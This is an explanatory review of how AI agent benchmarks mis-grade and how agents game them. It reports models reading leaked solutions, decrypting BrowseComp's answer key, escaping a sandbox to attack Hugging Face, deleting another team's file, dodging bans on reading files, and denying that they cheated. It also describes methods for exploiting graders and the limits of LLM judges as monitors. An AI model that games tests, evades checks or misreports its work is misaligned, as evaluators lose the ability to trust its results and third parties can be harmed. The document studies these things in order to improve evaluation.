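| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge looks for expected facts in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, version 4 | Program compares calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge reads the whole attempt | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

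These rates are a rough guide to the graders' accuracy. The rates for each benchmark come from only one agent (Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the others), and an agent that produces more borderline attempts will cause more disagreements between the grader and the experts. The experts may also have made mistakes. They spent a total of 89 hours on the review, about 11 minutes per attempt, or less than four minutes per expert if all three read every attempt. The paper does not report how often they agreed with one another before settling their differences.

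The direction of the mistakes is reported only for τ²-bench, where eight were false negatives and three were false positives, so the agent's official score was about 4.5 points too low. The 30.5% for LiveMCPBench is more worrying, but we can't tell from it whether that benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

The researchers looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 25 of which the official grader had marked as failed. For 20 of those failures, the stated reason was that the simulated system ended in the wrong state. In some of them, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in a detail irrelevant to the request, or the checker had stopped before the agent corrected its own mistake. These cases all get the same error label, so a developer cannot tell them apart without reading the attempts.

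### A right answer that failed

In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The grader still failed the agent because its answer did not contain the string "1628". According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, the $1,628 includes the reservations the customer was cancelling.

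The answer key was wrong here, and the text search graded every agent against it, so a better model cannot fix the problem. An agent that carelessly added up all the reservations would pass, which means the task rewards the error it was meant to catch.

The researchers list this example under τ²-bench's retail tasks, but it is an airline task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reproduces some of the benchmark's instructions, and the ones about cancelling and downgrading flights are labelled "airline". The 9.8% may therefore not describe the retail tasks alone.

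Their example of a false positive does come from a shop. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool. The agent passed because the unchanged database matched the target and the grading criteria did not require a return. This case is less clear than the first. If the target was an unchanged database, the reference solution cannot have included a return, so either its writer left out a step or the shop's rules did not allow the returns. If the rules did not allow them, the transfer may have been correct and the experts wrong.

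### A judge that writes its own criteria

In LiveMCPBench's default grader, a language model first reads the task and lists key points that a successful attempt should cover. A judge model then reads the attempt and decides whether it covers them. People had already written steps for each task, but the software uses these only if the first model fails to produce a list. Two runs of the grader can therefore apply different criteria to the same attempt. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the model the benchmark's designers recommended.

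Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs of the agent would differ by ten points or more about a fifth of the time.

It is tempting to blame the judge for all of this, but the agent also behaves differently from run to run. If s is the score and T is the set of attempts in a run, the variance of the score has two parts:

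Var(s) = Var(E[s | T]) + E[Var(s | T)].

The first part, how much the average grade changes between sets of attempts, comes from the agent. The second, how much the grade changes when the attempts stay the same, comes from the grader. Each of the 23 runs produced new attempts and graded them once, so the researchers could measure only the sum, as they acknowledge. To separate the parts, they would need to save the attempts and grade each set several times, both with fixed key points and with new ones.

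There may also have been a third source of variation that affected whole runs at once, such as a tool server going offline. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points, and it would reach that only if every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing. The observed standard deviation was slightly higher, at 5.4 points, but with only 23 runs the difference could be due to chance.

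### Credit for doing nothing

Comparing databases avoids the variation of an LLM judge, but it can pass an agent that has done no work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer may ask for a ticket change that the rules forbid. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An empty reply also leaves it unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

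This grading rule mainly inflates the scores of agents that tend not to act, because they pass more than a third of the airline tasks by default. It does not make every airline score 38 points too high, since an agent that checks the airline's rules and refuses deserves its pass, and one that changes the ticket anyway fails. The effect is much smaller in the retail tasks, of which only 6% are impossible.

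Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the design of tasks, the grading of outcomes and the reporting of results. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task design in seven, flaws in grading in seven and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. The grading flaws raised some scores and lowered others:

- KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. It ran each program on different numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data.
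- OSWorld understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points. Its scripts looked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 tasks had broken because the sites had changed.

These findings date from mid-2025, and some no longer apply. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's code repository, offers patches for the OSWorld tasks and for the flaw in τ-bench that gives credit to agents that do nothing. The patches help only if evaluators install them, and old scores remain in circulation.

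### Tools that report work they have not done

Graders also rely on the simulated tools. If the clinic's booking tool replied "appointment moved" without changing anything, neither the assistant nor a grader that relied on the reply would have reason to doubt it.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 tools from four benchmarks for faults of this kind. The researchers treated each tool's description as a contract that sets out when the tool should refuse a call and what a successful call should change. For three of the benchmarks, a program called each tool in a fresh environment and compared the state before and after with the contract. The researchers checked the fourth, MedAgentBench, by reading its code. They confirmed seven faulty tools and one faulty grading method.

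The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. The agent can read the records, but when it tries to add something to one, the software only checks that the request is in a readable format. It then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark changes the record. The grader looks for this message in the transcript and checks the contents of the request, but it does not read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that involve a change.

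In the original MedAgentBench paper, 12 models had success rates of between 0% and 71.33% on these tasks. The paper explains that the benchmark checks only whether a model wrote the right request, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would notice that a change had failed. An agent that looked at the record afterwards would find its entry missing and might reasonably send it again.

### When a simplification becomes a defect

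Every simulation leaves something out, so Bellibatlu and colleagues decide which omissions matter by comparing the tool's behavior with what the agent can read about it. A simplification is harmless if it is consistent with that text, and a defect if the tool does less than the text describes. An explanation in a research paper or a code comment does not count, because the agent never sees it. MedAgentBench's developers could therefore fix the defect by having the tool either change the record or reply that it only checked the request.

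τ²-bench has examples on both sides of the line. One airline tool changes a reservation without updating the list of available flights. This is harmless under the rule, because nothing the agent reads promises the update. The telecoms tool for adding mobile data, however, has a description which states that the phone line must be active, and its developers had disabled the check. When the researchers called it for a suspended line, it added 40 GB of data and an $80 charge.

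They then tested whether the grader would detect the defect. They took the reference solutions to 1,120 tasks and added steps that suspended the line before the data purchase and restored it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 modified solutions. After the researchers repaired the tool so that it refused to add data to a suspended line, the grader failed all of them, because the customer no longer had the extra data. This shows that the grader can pass solutions that rely on the defect, but not that this has affected any published score. None of the original reference solutions buys data for a suspended line, and nobody knows how often agents do.

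The rule protects the agent from being misled, but not the people who read the scores. Even if the agent is told that a tool saves nothing, a reader might still take a high "action success rate" to mean that the agent had updated patients' records.

The audit is weak evidence of how common such defects are, because the researchers included two of the benchmarks after finding faults in them. AgentDojo, a security benchmark, is the exception. The researchers checked all 25 of its tools that change something and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. One is supposed to remove cancelled events from a calendar, but the events still appear in searches. The true number may be higher, since the checking program caught only 11 of 51 faults the researchers had planted in real tools. People reading the code had found most of the main defects before the program ran.

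### Attempts that never reached the grader

A score can be wrong even if every verdict is right, because some attempts may have no verdict. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports this problem on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents that researchers at Princeton University run. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (Generalist). On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, scores were 13 points lower with the Generalist harness. Because of the missing verdicts, this gap does not by itself show that a general-purpose harness makes agents less accurate.

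The gap came from how the Generalist ended conversations. τ-bench grades an attempt only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist typically sent one closing message and exited, and the customer usually did not reply with the signal. In those cases the grader never ran, and HAL recorded the attempt as a failure. τ-bench graded only 51% of the Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

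Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's own rule to the results. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. The table shows five of the nine models, and its Tool-Calling scores are also regraded.

| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all attempts graded | Tool-Calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 49% |
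| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | 22% |

These are models from 2025, and HAL has paused the addition of new ones, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

Knowing the share of graded attempts would have warned readers about the problem, but would not have been enough to correct the score. If g is that share and p is the pass rate among graded attempts, then

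published score = g × p.

With a score of 30% and g at 51%, p is about 59%. That is far too high to use as the corrected score, because only about 27% of the attempts left ungraded passed when Liu graded them. Those attempts were not a random sample, so correcting the score required grading them.

The tie also depends on τ-bench's lenient rule, which generally passes tasks that only require the agent to look something up if the database is unchanged. Most of the Generalist's gain came from these tasks. On tasks that require a change, its accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, though that smaller gain is solid because all 23 of the attempts behind it contained the required change. The answer keys are also in doubt, since HAL's own page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. Liu's result therefore shows that the published gap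 was an error, but not that the two harnesses are equally good.

Liu reported the problem and two others on 3 September 2026. One of the others was that HAL had counted some costs twice. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. Notes on the leaderboard, dated 5 October, now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound and warn against comparing them directly with Tool-Calling's. The team responded quickly and openly, but the published scores stayed the same.

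The third problem is that HAL's records listed the grader's actions as the agent's own. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by carrying out the reference actions in the same environment as the agent. Liu found these actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed a complete solution. An expert who checked the verdict by hand and trusted such a record might overrule a correct fail.

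### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy would have caught all of these faults.

| Remedy | A fault it would reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check the state first, and limit the LLM judge | A judge that passes work the agent never did | A wrong answer key |
| Score calls, task and outcome separately | A correct request that changed nothing | An attempt with no grade |
| Apply the Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Credit for doing nothing | A tool that does less than it promises |
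| Publish the share of attempts graded | An attempt with no grade | A wrong verdict |

Vaghasiya and colleagues apply the first remedy in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, programs check facts such as whether a file exists or a database entry has changed. An LLM judge assesses only what the programs cannot, such as whether a message was clear, and cannot overrule a failed check. In a test with six models and 70 tasks, its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%.

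That is higher than for any of the four benchmarks in their audit, but the figure was reported by Tool-Veritas's own makers, who used different tasks and mostly different models and do not treat it as a controlled comparison. Agreement was also easy to reach because most attempts succeeded. Two graders passing attempts at random, one at Tool-Veritas's rate and the other at the experts' rate, would agree about 74% of the time. A fairer test would apply several grading methods to the same attempts and have outside experts judge those attempts without seeing the official verdicts.

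In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas failed an attempt that the experts passed, so its scores were on average 4.5 points too low, about the same bias as in the audit of τ²-bench. Although it agreed with the experts 95.5% of the time, its bias differed between models. The experts passed 66 of the 70 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66 of the 70 by MiniMax M3, while Tool-Veritas passed 66 and 62, a gap of almost six points between two equally successful models.

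Separate scores help people find mistakes but do not correct them. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose scoring separately whether the agent called its tools correctly, whether it completed the task and whether a check confirmed the outcome. In the $708 example, the tool calls and the database were right and only the text search failed. Reviewers with limited time could start with attempts like this, where the checks contradict one another. On every MedAgentBench task that requires a change, separate scores would show correct requests but no confirmed outcome.

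The checklist is most useful while developers are still building a benchmark. Its items include accepting every valid final state, checking that the agent has left unrelated data alone and measuring how well an LLM judge agrees with people. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of the benchmark's graders was meant to detect a successful database attack by searching the log for a delay command, but the command could appear there without running. This flaw had inflated results by 32.5%. Checking the design before release cannot prevent faults like HAL's, which arose when its maintainers combined a sound harness with a benchmark designed for conversations to end differently.

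Evaluators can also remove faulty tasks. HAL's curated version of the airline test, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Its verdicts should be more reliable, but each task is worth almost four percentage points, so luck on a few tasks affects the score more.

Correcting a grader also means that old and new scores are no longer comparable. When τ²-bench's developers corrected the grading of its banking tasks and regraded past results, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth without attempting any new tasks. Regrading can also introduce errors. In four files of telecoms results, Liu found that the newer software rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, which lowered the scores by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score. Liu recommends that leaderboards name the grader version behind every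 score and publish the changes whenever they regrade. τ²-bench's developers published the changes for the banking tasks, and since version 2.0 they have kept old and new results on separate tabs of the leaderboard.

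## Passing the test without doing the task

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still pass an agent that has not done the task. In the clinic test, the grader checks that the patient's appointment has moved to Wednesday. An agent could satisfy that check in three ways that tell evaluators little about its ability to manage appointments:

- It met the task and its solution in training, usually because both were on the public web. This is called contamination.
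- It finds the answer during the test, for example in a reference solution left on the machine.
- It satisfies the check by a shortcut, such as altering the record that the grader reads while leaving the appointment where it was. This is reward hacking, although many studies use the term for looking up answers as well.

The effect on a score can be large. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt for cheating, such as searching for published solutions. If p is the pass rate and c is the share of passes that involved cheating, then

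honest solve rate = p × (1 − c).

With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time and cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. That last figure is a low estimate of their ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out.

### When a shortcut looks like a solution

It isn't always obvious whether a model earned its pass. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent has to speed up a function. Claude Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tuned its code to the test data. The post counts this as cheating, but preparing results in advance is also a standard way to make software faster.

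The preparation saves time if people call the function many times on the same data. But if every call uses new data, the agent has only moved the work to a step the grader doesn't measure. An evaluator can check this by timing the whole program on data the agent has never seen.

Sometimes the instructions determine whether an action counts as a shortcut. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left reference solutions where agents could find them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to crack a password and realised that its approach would take hours. It read the reference solution to see which method to use, reasoning that a method was different from an answer, and then cracked the password itself. Its instructions had warned of a possible information leak and told it to solve the task as intended, so reading the solution was a shortcut.

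In another task, with no such warning, the same model read a file containing the reference solution and matched its own program to it. It told the user what it had done and offered to start again without the file. An evaluator still can't tell whether the model could have written the program unaided, though a user who only wanted a working program might be pleased.

### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

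SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in Python projects. An agent writes a fix, and the project's tests check whether it works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 with *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

One problem was an unintentional fault in the grading. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct fixes. If those tests rejected every legitimate fix, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%.

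The other reason was contamination. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found signs that every leading model, including its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had been trained on solutions from the benchmark. The two faults can also reinforce each other. If a test requires a detail that the bug report never mentions, a model can supply it from a memorized copy of the original fix but not by reasoning from the report.

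This is a good reason to ignore small differences between SWE-bench Verified scores, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But evidence that a model has seen some solutions doesn't show how many points it gained from them, or that it can't repair software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. New tasks reduce contamination, but they don't prevent agents from passing in other ways without doing the task. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), Zheng and colleagues describe experiments that revealed four ways agents get round the intended test on SWE-bench Pro. They conclude that the differences between leading models on this benchmark are partly artificial.

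New tasks also become old, and later models may have seen them. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set that is regularly refreshed. A model that does much better on the old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the old ones.

### Searching for the answer key

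An agent with access to the web can also find answers while it works. In early 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 problems of BrowseComp, the web-search test. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that after a long search failed, the model suspected that the question came from a test and began to search for that test. It ruled out another benchmark, GAIA, after comparing its question with 122 of GAIA's public ones, and eventually identified BrowseComp. It then found the encrypted answer key online, decrypted it and used the answer.

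This happened in two runs. Anthropic's post reports 11 cases in all in which the model's answers came from benchmark materials, which it mostly found in public sources such as papers and blogs. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still got eight right, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The case is therefore weak evidence that BrowseComp scores are inflated, but good evidence that encrypting the answers is not enough when the key is also public. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that agents began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens, so a short trial run would probably not have revealed the problem. Searching can also create new leaks. Anthropic's post mentions that some shopping sites turn each search query into a permanent web page, so a later agent may find an earlier agent's queries.

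A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Cheating of this kind is especially hard to interpret in a security test because, as Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, finding a weakness in the test draws on the same ability as finding one in the intended target. An agent that escapes the test environment has shown skill at attacking computers, but its score doesn't show that it can do the tasks it was set.

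### How exposed benchmarks are

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack to find such weaknesses before a test begins. It directs a coding agent to first work out how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material that a tested model can influence. The agent then looks for eight known types of flaw, and finally builds an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

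BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. The table shows the main weaknesses that made these scores possible.

| Weakness | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The grader shares an environment with the agent | Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench |
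| The answers are within the agent's reach | WebArena, MLE-Bench |
| The grader runs material supplied by the agent | NetArena, AgentBench |
| The grader matches text too loosely | WebArena |
| The scoring rules have gaps | MLE-Bench |

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks are exposed, since one shared flaw can affect more tasks than dozens of single-task flaws.

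A second audit produced much lower figures. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. An LLM judge discarded passes that looked like honest solutions. The models found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. They found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although BenchJack had scored almost 100% on Terminal-Bench.

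The gap probably exists mainly because BenchJack could read the grader's code, while these models saw only the task. In one of Zhong and colleagues' later experiments, agents with access to the code exploited a weakness twice, while agents without access missed it in all 49 attempts. BenchJack's figure is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and the 15% is closer to what a capable model could discover during an ordinary test if it set out to cheat, though later models may discover more.

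Both teams also tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs blocked almost all of BenchJack's original exploits, but a second audit found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though these may still have flaws that this auditor missed. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because repairing individual faults doesn't separate the grader from the agent.

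Repairing a grader can also make it reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by having one agent attack the grader, a second repair it and a third try to solve the task honestly. They keep a repair only if the honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, they replaced the third agent with a stored reference solution to save money. The repairs there blocked every known exploit, but they also blocked a legitimate programming technique that the reference solution didn't use. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

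### What agents do when nobody tells them to cheat

These audits measure what a model can exploit when told to, whereas Roth and colleagues measured how often agents take a shortcut without being told to. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and used monitoring software to record every time an agent opened the files. Five agents attempted each task without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent opened the files.

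| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

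For four of the five models, even the vaguest warning cut the rate by almost half or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, the rise could easily be due to chance. The warning failed in one run where the model's reasoning addressed whether using the reference solution was the vulnerability it had been told to avoid, and concluded that copying it was "valid problem-solving". GLM-5.2 got around the most specific warning by reasoning that a ban on reading the files might not cover running them.

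The specific warnings worked best, as explicit limits did in AM-Bench. But an evaluator can give a specific warning only after finding the weakness, so Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic condition.

The rates underestimate cheating in general because the software records only use of the planted shortcut, but they may overstate misconduct in the runs without a warning. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder tells agents to keep out, but its text only explains what the files are for. Under the vaguest warning, half of the first openings came in the first quarter of a run, which suggests many agents found the files while exploring rather than after an honest attempt failed. The study doesn't report how much opening the files raised scores.

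Other tests give very different rates. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, the same models cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the test, and a low rate on one test is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a different opportunity to cheat.

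The effect of instructions varies as well. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks, a detailed ban with a threat of failure lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own systems. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, from above 50%. Many of its shortcuts involve overlaps between training and test data, where a general appeal for validity wouldn't help because an agent may exploit the overlap without noticing.

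Agents also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If a benchmark lets a team of agents share their work, one agent's cheat could therefore spread to the whole team.

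### Whether the newest models cheat less

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Some scenarios involve tampering with the scorer, but others involve harm to third parties. In one of the latter, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

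| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table also suggests that newer models cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

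The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use than in tests. On a task where Claude Fable 5.2 usually had a chance to cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A model that responds this way could also behave better whenever it recognises such a test without being told. But the added sentence might instead have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome, and the post describes the results as very tentative.

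Another benchmark that peralice helped to develop gives less flattering figures: about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The two models had the same rate in Gray Swan's test. The newest models therefore probably take obvious shortcuts less often, but it is much less certain that they have stopped exploiting weak graders. Fable 5.2 still exploited one in the speed-up task, which wasn't designed as a trap.

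### Catching cheats from the record

Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore often have an LLM judge read the trajectories.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 tasks in which their judge identified an exploit and found no false alarms. They did not report how many exploits the judge missed, so their count of 323 may be too low.

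Less obvious cases are harder to detect. Anthropic's first search of the BrowseComp records missed several answers that had come from leaked materials, and a better search found them later. *Terminal Wrench*, which presents Zhong and colleagues' collection of exploits, reports that detection gets significantly worse when judges can't see the model's reasoning. This is a problem for outside evaluators whenever a developer withholds the reasoning.

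An agent's explanation of its work can also mislead readers. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first thought the flags were false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code.

False alarms, already a problem with rare misconduct in real sessions, also distort comparisons between models. If b is the true rate of cheating, d is the share of cheating that the judge catches and f is the share of honest runs it wrongly flags, then the reported rate is

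r = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 40% of runs, the reported rate is 39%. If it cheats in 1%, the reported rate is about 6%. A judge good enough to expose cheating by the models of early 2026 may therefore be too inaccurate to rank the newest ones. A reported rate as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% can include few false alarms, but it could still omit cheating that the judge failed to recognise.

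A program records each time an agent opens a planted file, which avoids false alarms about whether the agent opened it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for ordinary benchmarks, in which evaluators hide random strings where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a string appears in an agent's work, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, and evaluators should discard the score. This method catches only agents that reproduce a string, so evaluators still need to read the trajectories for other shortcuts.

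## Repeatability and the software around the model

A single score does not show how much an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next or with the software around the model. An agent can do a task honestly, satisfy a sound grader and still fail the same task the next day. The dental clinic's assistant might move one patient's check-up correctly and then, given an identical request, book the Monday slot she had ruled out. It might also work well in the evaluators' harness but badly in the clinic's, which presents the rules and tools differently.

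### At least once, or every time

To measure repeatability, evaluators run each task several times and report one of two figures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.8³, or 51.2%. A developer could truthfully describe this agent as nearly perfect or as succeeding only about half the time, depending on which metric they report.

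In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both figures from n attempts at each task, of which c succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave these formulas, which they average over all the tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. Because there are only two failures, every choice of three includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

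*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting the observed rate straight into the simpler formula consistently underestimates pass@k. For the same reason, doing this overestimates pass^k. Here, using the observed 80% gives a pass^k of 51.2% instead of 46.7%.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent that succeeds exactly once in three tries on every task averages 33.3%, and so does one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain their measures, and their results include a less extreme case. On AM-Bench's incomplete requests, the Codex harness had a higher average than the NullClaw harness, but agents in NullClaw more often succeeded in all three tries.

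| Agent or harness | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds once in three tries on every task | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Always succeeds on a third of the tasks | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Codex, average of five models | 22.2% | 36.1% | 9.7% |
| NullClaw, average of five models | 19.9% | 28.1% | 12.1% |

Most agents fall between the two extremes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three attempts 24% of the time and at least one 95% of the time. It actually passed all three 48.8% of the time and at least one 75.1% of the time, so it failed all three about a quarter of the time and had mixed results in the remaining quarter.

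The choice between the two measures depends on what happens to a failed attempt. If a programmer can test three versions of a program and keep one that works, pass@3 measures how often they will succeed. But pass@3 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of three answers is right. For customer service, where each failure reaches a customer, Yao and colleagues recommend pass^k. If an assistant gets 99% of bookings right, a clinic that makes 40 bookings a day would still get through only 67% of days without a mistake.

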